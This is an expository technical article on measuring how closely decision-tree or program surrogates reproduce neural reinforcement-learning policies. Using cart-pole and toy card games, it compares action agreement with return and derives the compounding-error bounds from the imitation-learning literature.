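# Measuring how faithfully a decision tree or program reproduces a neural policy: action agreement and return

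## What it means for a tree or program to reproduce a neural policy

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to act by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. The result is a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every situation. The policy is usually a neural network, made up of thousands or millions of numbers that don't explain why it chooses an action. Researchers therefore often copy a trained network, called the teacher, into a decision tree or short program, called the surrogate, which people can read and verification software can check. Before relying on the surrogate, one has to know how closely it matches the teacher. The answer depends on whether one compares the actions the two policies choose or the reward they collect.

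### Cart-pole, and a tree that plays it

Cart-pole, a test problem from the early 1980s, is small enough to show every part of the setup. *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dahlin, Kalagarla et al., 2020) describes a common version. A cart slides along a frictionless track with a pole hinged on top. The state is four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, the pole's angle from the vertical (positive to the right) and the velocity of its tip. The two actions are push left and push right. An episode starts with all four numbers drawn at random between −0.05 and 0.05. It ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, when the cart gets 2.4 units from the centre, or after 200 steps. Each step earns a reward of 1, so the return, which is the total reward in one episode, is the number of steps the episode lasts, up to 200. A policy's return is its average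 over many episodes.

The teacher in that study was a network with 38,531 parameters, and it earned the full 200 in each of 100 test episodes. A surrogate can be very much smaller. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpretability via Model Extraction*, extracted a decision tree with seven nodes from their own cart-pole network. Each internal node of such a tree tests one number against a threshold, and each leaf holds an action. Their whole tree boils down to this program:

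```
if pole_velocity >= -0.286 and pole_angle >= -0.071:
    push right
else:
    push left
```

Under Dahlin and colleagues' sign convention, the cart goes right unless the pole is leaning or swinging noticeably to the left. The rule's estimated return was 152.3, against 200.0 for the network. Slightly more complicated trees do better. The smallest tree with which Dahlin and colleagues reached 200 had six parameters: three thresholds and the three features they apply to.

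(Not everything that goes by the name "policy tree" is of this sort. Mern, Krishnan and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Local Tree Surrogate Policies*, build trees whose nodes are future actions, branching out from one starting state. The trees at issue here take in any state and give out an action.)

Distillation derives the tree from the network. In its basic form, called behavior cloning, one runs the teacher, records each state and the action the teacher chose there, fits a tree to these pairs as one would fit any classifier, and then lets the tree choose the actions. The defining feature of behavior cloning is that the tree trains only on states the teacher visited. Dahlin and colleagues ran their cart-pole teacher for 750 episodes and, after balancing the numbers of left and right pushes, had 148,452 state-action pairs to fit.

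### Where the word "fidelity" comes from

The usual word for a copy's closeness to its original is older than the distillation of policies. In the late 1980s researchers began to extract if-then rules from neural networks that sorted examples into classes, and by the mid-1990s there were enough methods to need a common yardstick. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, proposed four criteria: accuracy, fidelity, consistency and comprehensibility. Dancey, Bandar and McLean (2007), in *Logistic Model Tree Extraction From Artificial Neural Networks*, write the first two as probabilities. With $\hat c$ for the extracted rules, $nn$ for the network, $X$ for a fresh example and $C$ for its true class,

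$$\text{accuracy} = P(\hat c(X) = C), \qquad \text{fidelity} = P(\hat c(X) = nn(X)).$$

Extracted rules are consistent if separate training sessions of the network lead to the same rules. *Rule Extraction* (Zhou, 2004) gives a looser definition, in which the rules may differ as long as they classify the test examples alike. Comprehensibility is measured by size, which in practice means the number of rules and the number of conditions in each.

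Accuracy and fidelity conflict wherever the network is wrong. Zhou notes that on a test example the network misclassifies, extracted rules can match the network or the truth, but not both, so past a certain point any gain in one measure is a loss in the other. The two measures also differed when Craven and Shavlik tested their algorithm Trepan in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. Trepan uses the network to label as many extra examples as the tree needs. On a data set of DNA promoters, the tree agreed with the network on 85.7% of test examples and was correct on 87.6%.

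A control problem provides rewards but no labels for the correct action in each state, so return replaces accuracy, while agreement with the teacher still measures fidelity. The analogy is not exact, because fidelity in the 1995 sense refers to "a fresh example", and in control it is no longer obvious where fresh examples should come from.

### When one decision leads to the next

A policy's action helps determine the next state, and through it every later state in the episode, whereas a classifier's wrong answer on one test example doesn't affect the next example.

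In *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, Craven (1996) applied Trepan to a network that dispatched elevators in a simulated ten-storey building. For each car, the network decided whether to stop or continue. Craven recorded 16,623 of its decisions over 30 simulated hours and extracted a tree with only four internal nodes. He then measured fidelity on three more 30-hour recordings, each with a different mix of upward and downward traffic. The tree agreed with the network in 89.4%, 90.8% and 91.9% of the states, so agreement was similar across the traffic mixes, including two that were absent from the training recording. But the network was controlling the elevators in all three recordings. If the tree had been in control, cars would have stopped at different floors, different passengers would have been left waiting, and the building would have reached states that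 the recordings may not contain. Craven's elevator results don't include waiting times with the tree in control.

Covariate shift is the difference between the states a surrogate was trained or tested on and the states it reaches when it acts. Suppose a cloned cart-pole tree pushes the wrong way once. The pole now leans further than it ever did under the teacher, the recording has few or no examples from there, and the tree takes whatever action is stored in the leaf that covers that state. Another mistake becomes more likely, and how fast the mistakes accumulate depends on the length of the episode.

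DAgger (for "dataset aggregation"), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011, changes the recipe to deal with this. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, set out the loop for decision trees:

1. Let the teacher act, record its states and actions, and fit a tree. This round is plain behavior cloning.
2. Let the tree act, and record the states it reaches. Label each one with the action the teacher would have taken there.
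3. Add the new examples to the old ones and fit a new tree to all of them.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a set number of rounds, then keep the tree that does best in cross-validation.

VIPER also resamples the examples so that states where a wrong action could greatly reduce the return count for more. A recording of the teacher is not enough for DAgger, which requires access to the environment and a teacher that can label any state the student reaches.

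### Three measures

Write $\pi^*$ for the teacher and $\hat\pi$ for the surrogate, and let $T$ be the horizon, the number of steps in an episode. For any policy $\pi$, let $d_t^{\pi}(s)$ be the probability that the system is in state $s$ at step $t$ when $\pi$ chooses the actions. The average over steps,

$$d^{\pi}(s) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} d_t^{\pi}(s),$$

is the state distribution of $\pi$: how often each state occurs when that policy is in control. Teacher-state agreement and surrogate-state agreement differ only in whose distribution they use:

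$$A_{\text{teacher}} = P_{s \sim d^{\pi^*}}\big(\hat\pi(s) = \pi^*(s)\big), \qquad A_{\text{surrogate}} = P_{s \sim d^{\hat\pi}}\big(\hat\pi(s) = \pi^*(s)\big).$$

The return difference ignores individual actions. With $r(s_t)$ for the reward at step $t$ and $R(\pi)$ for the average return,

$$\Delta = R(\pi^*) - R(\hat\pi), \qquad R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t)\right].$$

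The surrogate has reached return parity when $\Delta$ is zero within measurement error. Notation varies between papers. Bastani and colleagues, for instance, use disagreement over the surrogate's own states, $1 - A_{\text{surrogate}}$, and write return as a cost, with a minus sign.

| Measure | Which policy acts | What one compares | What one needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher-state agreement | Teacher | Actions, state by state | A recording of the teacher |
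| Surrogate-state agreement | Surrogate | Actions, state by state | The environment, plus the teacher to label new states |
| Return difference | Each in its own episodes | Total reward | The environment |

Perfect teacher-state agreement implies perfect surrogate-state agreement, and vice versa, and either implies a return difference of zero. This is because both policies start from the same distribution of states. If they choose the same action in every state that can occur at step $t$, they produce the same distribution at step $t+1$, and so on to the end of the episode. A return difference of zero does not imply perfect agreement. In cart-pole, every policy that keeps the pole up for 200 steps earns 200, however much the pole wobbles and whichever direction the policy pushes at each step.

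When agreement is below 100%, trees with similar agreement can earn very different returns. Bastani and colleagues compared two cart-pole trees, each limited to 31 nodes. One matched the network's action on 86.8% of held-out test states and earned a return of 190.0. The other matched on 83.8% and earned 35.6, which means it balanced the pole for over 150 fewer steps.

### Agreement over which states?

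An agreement figure is an average over some set of states, so it can't be interpreted without knowing the set. The two definitions above each specify a set, but published figures may use a third, such as a regular grid over the possible states. Dahlin and colleagues used such a grid for cart-pole. They divided the range of each of the four state variables into ten steps, giving 10,000 grid points, and calculated the share on which the tree and network chose the same action.

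The grid gives equal weight to a cart in the middle of the track with its pole upright and a cart at the far edge with its pole about to fall. A good policy rarely or never reaches the second state. Dahlin and colleagues suspect that this is why their grid scores tracked return so loosely for some of their surrogates. The grid's velocity range is also too narrow, since it limits both velocities to between −0.05 and 0.05. The seven-node rule from earlier tests whether the pole's velocity is at least −0.286, and every point on the grid passes that test. Deleting the velocity condition from the program would not change its agreement with the network on this grid, although the edited program would balance the pole differently.

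Even when the set of states is specified, the agreement figure depends on how episodes of different lengths are weighted. Suppose a surrogate controls three cart-pole episodes. Two last 200 steps with full agreement, and the third ends after 20 steps, with agreement in 10 of them. Pooling all the states gives 410 out of 420, or 97.6%, while averaging the three episodes' percentages gives 83.3%. Pooling is the more natural reading of "share of states", but it gives the least weight to the episodes that failed soonest.

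### What the surrogate is for

Which measure to use, and over which states, follows from the job the surrogate has to do.

Sometimes the surrogate is meant to replace the network, perhaps because the network is too slow or too large for the hardware. The surrogate's own actions then affect which states it reaches, and it should be judged by the return it earns there. Zhou calls the corresponding case in classification "rule extraction *using* neural networks" and argues that fidelity should not be used to judge it. The network was a tool for getting good rules, so rules that outperform it are a success. That argument is persuasive as long as the reward captures everything the user cares about. The cart-pole reward doesn't measure wobble, so a user who trusted the network partly because it kept the motion smooth would have reason to check agreement as well.

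The surrogate may instead be used to explain a network that stays in service. Bastani and colleagues intended this use, in which people study the tree while the original model keeps running so that no performance is lost. Their cart-pole rule is an example of what a tree can reveal. It favours states where the cart is moving left, and an animation showed them that the cart drifts left at the start of each run, which had left states where it moves right relatively unexplored. Whether such a finding also applies to the network depends on how well the two agree in the states the network visits, so teacher-state agreement is the natural measure. Return matters much less here, and Zhou even calls it undesirable for extracted rules to be more accurate than their network, since they then no longer show how the network works. High agreement is not sufficient either, because it compares only outputs.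 If two features rise and fall together in the recorded states, a tree can match the network's actions while relying on the wrong one. A tree small enough to understand easily may also be too small to agree with the network very often, a tension that Mern and colleagues count among the major difficulties of surrogate models.

Finally, the surrogate may come with a formal proof. Decision trees are far easier to verify than networks because they split the state space into simple regions. Bastani and colleagues extracted a cart-pole tree that earned perfect reward, then computed a region around the goal state from which the tree provably brings the system back to that state, under a polynomial approximation of the physics. This theorem is about the tree, so if the tree is deployed, its agreement with the network doesn't affect whether the theorem holds, and return measures whether the proven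 controller is also useful. If the network is deployed instead, the guarantee carries over directly only when the two policies agree in every state the system can reach from the starting points the theorem covers. Average agreement can't establish this, because even at 99.9% the policies differ in one state in a thousand, and a single disagreement could be enough to break a guarantee that the pole never falls.

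## How single-step errors add up over an episode

Measuring teacher-state agreement requires only a recording of the teacher, but the result gives a loose bound on the loss of return. How loose the bound is depends on the length of the episode and how much return a mistake loses.

Assume that both policies are deterministic. The surrogate is a hard tree, with one fixed action in each leaf, and the teacher always takes its top-rated action. Episodes last $T$ steps, and each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, which may depend on the action as well as the state. (If an episode can end early, pad it with steps that earn nothing and in which the policies count as agreeing.)

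### Up to the first disagreement

The share of the teacher's states in which the surrogate would act differently is $e = 1 - A_{\text{teacher}}$. If $e_t$ is that share at step $t$ alone, then $e$ is the average of $e_0, \dots, e_{T-1}$.

Now start two copies of the environment in the same state and feed both the same random draws, so that the same action in the same state always has the same result. The teacher controls one copy and the surrogate the other. While the policies agree, the copies stay in identical states and earn identical rewards. They can part only at a step where the policies disagree, and when that first happens the surrogate is still in a state that the teacher has reached too. The first disagreement therefore always shows up in the teacher's own episode, and one can estimate its probability without ever running the surrogate. Let $\delta$ be the probability that a teacher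 episode contains at least one disagreement. It can't exceed the sum of the probabilities for the separate steps, so

$$\delta \le e_0 + e_1 + \dots + e_{T-1} = Te.$$

After the first disagreement the surrogate may be in states that the teacher never visits, and agreement on the teacher's states puts no limit on what it does there. At worst it earns 0 at every step where the teacher would have earned 1, a loss of at most $T$. Hence

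$$\Delta \le T\delta \le T^2 e.$$

Ross and Bagnell (2010) derived a bound of this form, which grows with the square of the horizon, in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010; conference version 2011) restated it in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, which introduced DAgger. The argument doesn't require smooth policies, so it covers hard trees and any program that returns one action per state. By the same reasoning, the probability of any event one wants to rule out, such as a fall, is at most $\delta$ higher under the surrogate than under the teacher.

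A more careful count slightly improves the constant. If the first disagreement comes at step $t$, only the remaining $T-t$ steps can be lost, so the loss is at most the sum of $e_t(T-t)$ over all steps. When disagreements are equally likely at every step, this sum is $eT(T+1)/2$, about half of $T^2e$. Early mistakes can lose more return than late ones, and an average over all steps doesn't show when they occur.

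No cleverer argument can remove the square altogether, because there are problems in which the loss really is that large. Take a surrogate that errs only at the first step, does so in a share $Te$ of episodes, and earns nothing for the rest of each of those episodes. Averaged over all the teacher's steps its disagreement is exactly $e$, and its loss is $T^2e$ if the teacher always earns the maximum. Ross and Bagnell had an example with the same arithmetic. In terms of cost, where $J$ is the expected total cost and each step costs between 0 and 1, their learner ends up with

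$$J(\hat\pi) = (1 - Te)\,J(\pi^*) + T^2 e,$$

which is the teacher's cost in the episodes without a mistake plus the full cost $T$ in the others.

Ross and colleagues also cite an example that Kääriäinen gave in 2006, in which the damage is less sudden. A learner predicts each item of a sequence from the item before it. In training it always sees the correct previous item, and it errs with probability $e$. At test time it has to work from its own previous output, and the expected number of mistakes in $T$ items becomes

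$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2e)^{T+1}}{4e} + \frac12.$$

For $T = 100$ and $e = 0.01$ this is about 28.7, whereas multiplying the training error by $T$ gives 1. The formula applies to a sequence of two symbols in which one mistake makes every later output wrong until another mistake corrects them.

One can also let agreement itself be the reward, with 1 for every step in which the surrogate does what the teacher would do. The teacher then earns $T$ by definition, and the bound becomes a statement about the two kinds of agreement. With $\tilde e = 1 - A_{\text{surrogate}}$ for disagreement on the surrogate's own states,

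$$\tilde e \le Te.$$

In episodes of 100 steps, a surrogate can agree with the teacher on 99% of the teacher's states and still disagree with it in every state the surrogate reaches when it acts. This happens if the surrogate's first move is wrong in every episode and all its later moves are wrong too. That case is extreme, but 99% agreement doesn't rule it out. The argument also works with the roles exchanged, so $e \le T\tilde e$. Someone who uses the tree to explain a network that stays in service therefore can't assume that agreement measured on the tree's own episodes also holds on the network's.

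### Two games with 99% agreement

A game of 100 rounds gives a case between the extremes. In each round, the environment draws one of 100 cards, with replacement, and each card has one correct reply. The teacher always replies correctly and earns a point in every round. The surrogate is a tree that gives the wrong reply to exactly one card, so its teacher-state agreement is 99%. Its errors are independent across rounds because the draws are independent.

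The chance that it gets through an episode without a mistake is $0.99^{100} \approx 0.366$. So about 37% of episodes contain no disagreement and $\delta$ is about 63%. (The estimate $Te$ gives 1, which is true but useless.)

Suppose first that a wrong reply ends the game, with no point for that round or any later one. The surrogate earns its $k$-th point only if its first $k$ replies are all correct, so its expected return is

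$$\sum_{k=1}^{100} 0.99^k = 99\,(1 - 0.99^{100}) \approx 63.$$

If a wrong reply loses only the point for its own round, the expected return is 99. The tree, teacher, cards and action agreement are the same in both versions. The quadratic bound allows a loss of up to 100, the teacher's entire return, in either version.

Measuring agreement on the rounds the surrogate actually plays would also fail to distinguish the two versions of the game, which differ only in the consequence of a mistake. When a mistake ends the game, the surrogate averages 0.634 mistakes over 63.4 rounds per episode, so it errs in 1% of its rounds, the same rate as in the forgiving version.

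Return also depends on how the errors are spread over episodes. If the environment instead draws a single card at the start and shows it in all 100 rounds, teacher-state agreement is still 99%, but 99 episodes in 100 have no disagreements and the other has one in every round. The expected return is then 99, even if a wrong reply ends the game. Assuming independent errors is therefore convenient in a worked example but unsafe for real policies, whose disagreements often depend on where the episode started or on a region of states where the system stays for many steps.

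### Counting disagreements on the surrogate's own states

The quadratic bound has to write off the whole remainder of the episode after the first disagreement, because a test on the teacher's states contains no information about what the surrogate does next. A test on the surrogate's own states does contain it. Ross and colleagues proved that in this case

$$\Delta \le u\,T\,\tilde e,$$

where $u$ is the largest action gap: the most that one can lose, in any state the surrogate reaches, by taking another action than the teacher's once and then following the teacher.

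Their proof moves from the teacher to the surrogate one step at a time. Let $\pi_k$ be the policy that follows the surrogate for the first $k$ steps and the teacher from then on, so that $\pi_0$ is the teacher and $\pi_T$ the surrogate. The return difference splits into $T$ pieces:

$$\Delta = \sum_{k=0}^{T-1} \big[R(\pi_k) - R(\pi_{k+1})\big].$$

The neighbouring policies $\pi_k$ and $\pi_{k+1}$ both follow the surrogate for steps 0 to $k-1$, so they reach step $k$ with the same distribution of states. At step $k$, $\pi_k$ takes the teacher's action and $\pi_{k+1}$ takes the surrogate's, and afterwards both follow the teacher. If the two actions match, that state adds nothing to the difference in return between $\pi_k$ and $\pi_{k+1}$. If they differ, it adds the state's action gap, which is at most $u$. The probability that the actions differ at step $k$ is the surrogate's disagreement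 rate at that step, so summing over the steps bounds the total difference in return between teacher and surrogate by $uT\tilde e$.

The product $T\tilde e$ is the expected number of disagreements in an episode that the surrogate plays. Each disagreement lowers the expected return by at most $u$, because the proof compares it with the teacher taking over immediately afterwards, and later mistakes have their own terms in the sum. This replaces a factor of $T$ in the bound with $u$, which makes the bound tighter when $u$ is small compared with $T$.

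In the card game with the mild penalty, $u = 1$ and the surrogate makes one mistake per episode on average, so the bound and the actual loss are both 1. When a mistake ends the game, $u = 100$ and the surrogate makes 0.634 mistakes per episode on average, so the bound is 63. The actual loss is 37. The bound is higher because it counts every mistake as if it happened in the first round.

Ross and colleagues describe two situations in which $u$ doesn't grow with the horizon. If the only cost is disagreement with the teacher, $u$ is at most 1. If the teacher can recover from the surrogate's mistakes, returning within a few steps to the states it would have visited anyway, $u$ is bounded by a constant. For example, if the effect of a mistake shrinks by a factor of $\exp(-c)$ at each step, its total cost is of the order of the geometric series $1 + \exp(-c) + \exp(-2c) + \dots = 1/(1-\exp(-c))$.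 For $c = 0.1$ that is about 10.5, whether the episode lasts a hundred steps or a million.

If the teacher cannot recover from some mistakes, $u$ can be of order $T$, and the bound is quadratic again. Bastani and colleagues give the example of cart-pole, where all later reward is lost once the pole falls. In most states one wrong push does no harm, since the teacher can correct it at the next step. But $u$ is a maximum over all the states the surrogate can reach, so a few states in which the pole is about to tip are enough to make it large. Weighting each disagreement by its own action gap avoids applying this worst case to every disagreement.

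The inequality $\Delta \le uT\tilde e$ holds for any policy, so one can measure $\tilde e$ for a finished hard tree and apply it. The DAgger paper also gives a guarantee about training, but it doesn't cover hard trees. It states that after a number of rounds that grows roughly in proportion to $T$, at least one of the policies DAgger has produced will have a disagreement on its own states close to that of the best policy in the class on all the data gathered. This guarantee requires a learner whose average loss over the rounds approaches that of the best fixed policy, and the proof obtains one by assuming that the loss is strongly convex. Bastani and colleagues point out that the loss for decision trees isn't convex, so no learning algorithm is guaranteed to meet this requirement for them, and VIPER uses DAgger's procedure as a heuristic. One therefore has to measure a tree's disagreement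 after training it with DAgger.

### When the teacher has been where the surrogate goes

The worst cases above all depend on the surrogate ending up somewhere the teacher's recording doesn't cover. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, made this into a condition. Let $C$ be the largest ratio, over all states, between how often the surrogate visits a state and how often the teacher does. If $C = 3$, the surrogate reaches no state more than three times as often as the teacher. Its disagreement on its own states can then be at most $C$ times its disagreement on the teacher's states, so $\tilde e \le Ce$. Put this into the linear bound, keep the quadratic one as a fallback, and the result is theirs:

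$$\Delta \le \min(T\,C\,u\,e,\; T^2 e).$$

(They also print the quadratic bound with disagreement counted on the learner's states, where Ross and colleagues count it on the teacher's. Both versions are true, since $u$ can never exceed $T$, but they are not the same statement.)

Spencer and colleagues distinguish three regimes. In the easy regime, the learner's policy class contains the teacher, so with enough data the disagreement goes to zero and no errors compound. In the Goldilocks regime, the class doesn't contain the teacher, but the teacher at least occasionally visits every state the learner will visit, so $C$ is finite. In the hard regime, the class doesn't contain the teacher and the learner reaches states the teacher never visits. $C$ is then infinite, and quadratic growth is unavoidable unless one can ask the teacher what to do in those states.

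The bound doesn't require smooth policies, so it holds for hard trees. Each node in a tree tests one variable against a threshold, so the tree's boundaries run parallel to the axes. If the network switches from left to right along a slanted line in the space of angles and velocities, a tree can only follow that line as a staircase, and a closer fit takes more leaves. A tree small enough to read will therefore usually keep some disagreement however much data it gets, which puts it outside the easy regime. Assuming a finite $C$ isn't safe either, because a good cart-pole teacher may never let the pole lean ten degrees, while a mediocre tree will.

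Spencer and colleagues cloned teachers on seven standard control benchmarks, using 25 recorded episodes for each and no correction for covariate shift, and averaged the results over seven random seeds. On cart-pole, teacher and clone both scored 500 out of 500. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the teacher scored 3,554 and the clone 3,258. On the four-legged Ant, the teacher scored 4,186 and the clone 3,353, with a spread of 1,801 for the clone. In nearly every case the clone was within the teacher's margin of error. Spencer and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks all belong to the easy regime and can't show how errors compound. But they did not restrict the class of policies. Cart-pole is no longer easy for trees limited to 31 nodes, such as the earlier one that scored 35.6 out of 200.

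They also explain how a clone can look good on the recording and still fail. A driver who is braking at one moment is nearly always braking at the next, so a learner that gets the previous action as an input will come to rely on it. When it then brakes by mistake, that input makes it keep braking. Suppose the teacher repeats its previous action in 98% of steps, and the tree has shrunk to a single node with the rule "repeat the previous action". Its teacher-state agreement is 98%, but in control it never changes its action.

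Spencer and colleagues propose disagreement on the learner's own states as the standard measure of success for imitation. Measuring it takes a lot of work when the demonstrator is human, so much of their paper covers ways to use a fixed recording and a simulator instead, for instance by giving more weight to recorded states that the learner visits often. In policy distillation the teacher is a network, which can easily label a million states. Given a simulator, measuring $\tilde e$ directly is easier than estimating $C$, and it still works when $C$ is infinite.

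### Whole episodes instead of single steps

A different line of theory has made the dependence on the horizon vanish, at least in one sense. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, credit Foster and colleagues with showing in 2024 that behavior cloning may suffer no harm from long episodes if one trains it with the log-loss. That loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the copy gives to the teacher's action, the usual choice for models that predict text. The measure of closeness behind the result is the Hellinger distance between distributions over whole episodes. If $P(\tau)$ and $Q(\tau)$ are the probabilities of the complete sequence $\tau$ of states and actions under the teacher and under the copy, the squared distance is

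$$D^2 = \sum_\tau \left(\sqrt{P(\tau)} - \sqrt{Q(\tau)}\right)^2.$$

For two deterministic policies, $D^2 = 2\delta$, where $\delta$ is the share of teacher episodes with at least one disagreement. Both policies produce an episode without disagreements with the same probability, so its term is zero. At most one of the policies can produce an episode with a disagreement, and adding up the terms for these episodes gives $2\delta$.

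The horizon drops out of the bound because the measure of closeness already accounts for it. The first-disagreement argument gave $\Delta \le T\delta$ for rewards of up to 1 per step. If the total reward of an episode can't exceed 1, as in a win-or-lose game, the same argument gives $\Delta \le \delta$. But a fixed error rate per step still raises $\delta$, the probability that an episode contains a disagreement, as episodes get longer. In the card game, 99% agreement per step means that 63% of episodes contain a disagreement, and with 500 rounds the share would be above 99%.

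The inequality in terms of $\delta$ applies to hard trees without change, but the training guarantee fits them less well. A hard tree gives its chosen action probability 1 and every other action probability 0, so its log-loss is infinite if it disagrees with the teacher even once in the data. Storing the frequencies of the teacher's actions in each leaf makes the loss finite, but the policy with the small loss then draws its action at random from those frequencies, while the tree people deploy takes the most frequent action in each leaf. The teacher also usually lies outside the policy class when the student is a small tree. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) studies this case, and says that earlier work on efficient imitation learning had concentrated on classes that contain the teacher, although perfect imitation is often impossible in practice.

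### Actions that are numbers

Checking whether two actions are identical doesn't work when the action is a continuous quantity, such as the torque on a joint. A tree for such a task stores one constant in each leaf, while the network's torque varies continuously with the state, so the two match exactly only in isolated states. A tree that is never off by more than 0.01 can have 0% agreement. The quadratic bound still holds, but with $e = 1$ it allows a loss of $T^2$, even though no policy can lose more than $T$. Simchowitz and colleagues prove more generally that, from $n$ exact samples of a function whose slope never exceeds 1, one can learn the function to within an error of order $1/n$, yet the expected share of points where the learned value is exactly right stays at zero.

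The obvious fix is to measure the distance between the teacher's action and the copy's. How much return the copy can lose when that distance is small on the teacher's states depends on the physics. Simchowitz and colleagues show that the loss is at most $L$ times the distance summed over the episode, if a small change to an action changes the remaining return under the copy's control by at most $L$ times the size of that change. They derive such an $L$ for copies whose actions vary continuously with the state and that, together with the system they control, make disturbances die out.

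Their main result is negative, and it concerns systems that look harmless. They consider systems in which disturbances fade exponentially, both when nobody acts and when the teacher is in control. They construct a family of such problems in which some learner gets the error on the teacher's states down to a small value $\varepsilon_n$ from $n$ recorded episodes. Yet for every learner that returns a simple policy, there is a problem in the family where the error in operation is at least a constant times

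$$\min\left(1.05^{T}\varepsilon_n,\; \frac{1}{ML^2}\right).$$

Here $L$ limits how steeply the copy's action can change with the state, and $M$ limits how quickly that slope can change. A simple policy is smooth in this sense and depends only on the current state, and any random noise it adds has the same distribution in every state. The factor $1.05^T$ is about 130 for 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200.

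In the proof, the recordings fit two different pairs of system and teacher, and the learner can't tell which pair it is facing. Each teacher keeps its own system under control but would destabilize the other one. Doing nothing would be safe, since both systems settle on their own, but it would imitate the teacher poorly. Any simple policy that imitates well on the recorded states destabilizes one of the two systems, and its small errors then grow over time. In a simulation of such a system, a network trained by ordinary cloning drifted further and further from the teacher's path. Zero input and pure random noise gave larger errors than the network at the start but smaller ones by the end.

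A hard tree jumps at every threshold, so it isn't a simple policy, and the theorem doesn't cover it. Simchowitz and colleagues show that their construction fails if any of the three conditions, including smoothness, is dropped. The positive result with the constant $L$ doesn't cover trees either, because its proof needs a copy without jumps, so neither theorem settles how errors grow for trees in stable systems. Another of their theorems, for systems that may be unstable, so that disturbances can grow by themselves, does cover trees. It shows that exponential error growth is unavoidable in the worst case for any method that learns only from recordings of the teacher, whatever class of policies it uses.

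Both negative results assume that the learner doesn't know how the system responds to actions and can't test them. Someone who distills a network with access to a simulator can avoid the worst case by running the tree in the simulator and observing the results.

### From a reported figure to a guarantee

For cart-pole with 200 steps and a teacher that earns the full 200, the question is what a paper would have to report for a reader to be sure, without further tests, that the surrogate loses at most 10 steps on average. The values of $u$ and $C$ here are only illustrative.

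| Reported figure | What else one must know | Largest possible loss | Value needed for a loss of at most 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher-state agreement | Nothing | $T^2e$ | 99.975% |
| Teacher-state agreement | $C$ and $u$ | $TCue$ | 99.67% if $C=3$ and $u=5$ |
| Surrogate-state agreement | $u$ | $uT\tilde e$ | 99% if $u=5$, 99.975% if $u=200$ |
| Share of teacher episodes without any disagreement | Nothing | $T\delta$ | 95% |

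Teacher-state agreement alone guarantees nothing about return unless $e$ is below $1/T$, meaning less than one disagreement per episode on average. Agreement must therefore exceed 99.5% for 200-step episodes and 99.9% for 1,000-step episodes. The 31-node cart-pole trees, with 86.8% and 83.8% agreement, were far below this threshold, so theory gave no reason to expect similar returns from them. The same recording also gives the share of episodes without a disagreement, which provides a tighter bound than the per-step figure whenever disagreements are concentrated in a few episodes.

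An inference about return from surrogate-state agreement is only as reliable as the estimate of $u$. The linear bound can also be used in reverse. The tree with 83.8% agreement earned 35.6, a loss of 164.4 steps. If it had agreed with the teacher equally often on the states it reached itself, padding included, it would have made about 32 wrong pushes per 200-step episode, and at least one of them would have had to lose more than five steps. So either a single push lost that much, or the tree agreed with the teacher less often on its own states than on the held-out ones. Finding out which would require running the tree.

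These bounds all limit how much worse than the teacher the surrogate can be. They don't give a minimum loss, so low agreement does not prove low return. For a regression tree with continuous actions, even a very small average distance from the teacher guarantees nothing about the return, because the constant $L$ needed to convert distance into a bound on return is usually unavailable for a policy with jumps.

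## Why the cost of a disagreement matters as well as the count

The linear bound $\Delta \le uT\tilde e$ weights every disagreement by the largest action gap, $u$. Weighting each disagreement by its own action gap instead turns the inequality into an equation.

### Return lost as a sum of action gaps

Write $V_t(s)$ for the return the teacher can expect from step $t$ onward when it starts in state $s$. Write $Q_t(s,a)$ for the return it can expect if someone forces the action $a$ in that state and the teacher chooses freely from the next step on. The action gap of $a$ in $s$ is the difference,

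$$G_t(s,a) = V_t(s) - Q_t(s,a),$$

which is zero when $a$ is the teacher's own action. Bastani and colleagues prove that, for any surrogate,

$$\Delta = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_t^{\hat\pi}}\big[G_t(s, \hat\pi(s))\big].$$

The return lost equals the sum of the action gaps over the states the surrogate visits.

The proof of the linear bound contains this equation. If one policy switches from the surrogate to the teacher just before step $t$ and another switches just after it, their returns differ by the average gap $G_t(s, \hat\pi(s))$ over the states the surrogate reaches at step $t$. Summing these differences over all steps gives the whole return difference, and replacing every gap with $u$ is the only further step needed to get the bound.

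The identity is older than policy distillation. In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) call it the performance difference lemma and credit it to Howard (1960) and to Kakade and Langford (2002).

We can check this with the card game in which a wrong reply ends play. The surrogate gives its first wrong reply in round $k$ with probability $0.01 \times 0.99^{k-1}$, and that reply forfeits $101-k$ points. Multiplying the probability by the points forfeited and summing over the 100 rounds gives 37 points, which is the actual loss.

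Agreement and return turn out to be two ways of adding up the same list. Let $s_t$ be the surrogate's state at step $t$ of its own episode, and let $D_t$ be 1 if the two policies choose different actions there, and 0 otherwise. Then

$$T\tilde e = \sum_t \mathbb{E}[D_t], \qquad \Delta = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[D_t\, G_t(s_t, \hat\pi(s_t))\big].$$

Surrogate-state agreement counts each disagreement as 1, while the return difference weights it by its action gap. The two measures are guaranteed to rank surrogates in the same order only if all action gaps are equal, and in most control problems the gaps differ widely. In Pong, a paddle that moves the wrong way has plenty of time to recover if the ball is at the other end of the screen, but it loses the point if the ball is about to arrive. A state with a large action gap, like the second one, is called a critical state.

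A gap can also be negative, because the teacher need not be optimal and the surrogate may happen to choose a better action. Gains and losses cancel in the sum, so the surrogate can match the teacher's return despite many harmful disagreements, if enough beneficial ones offset them.

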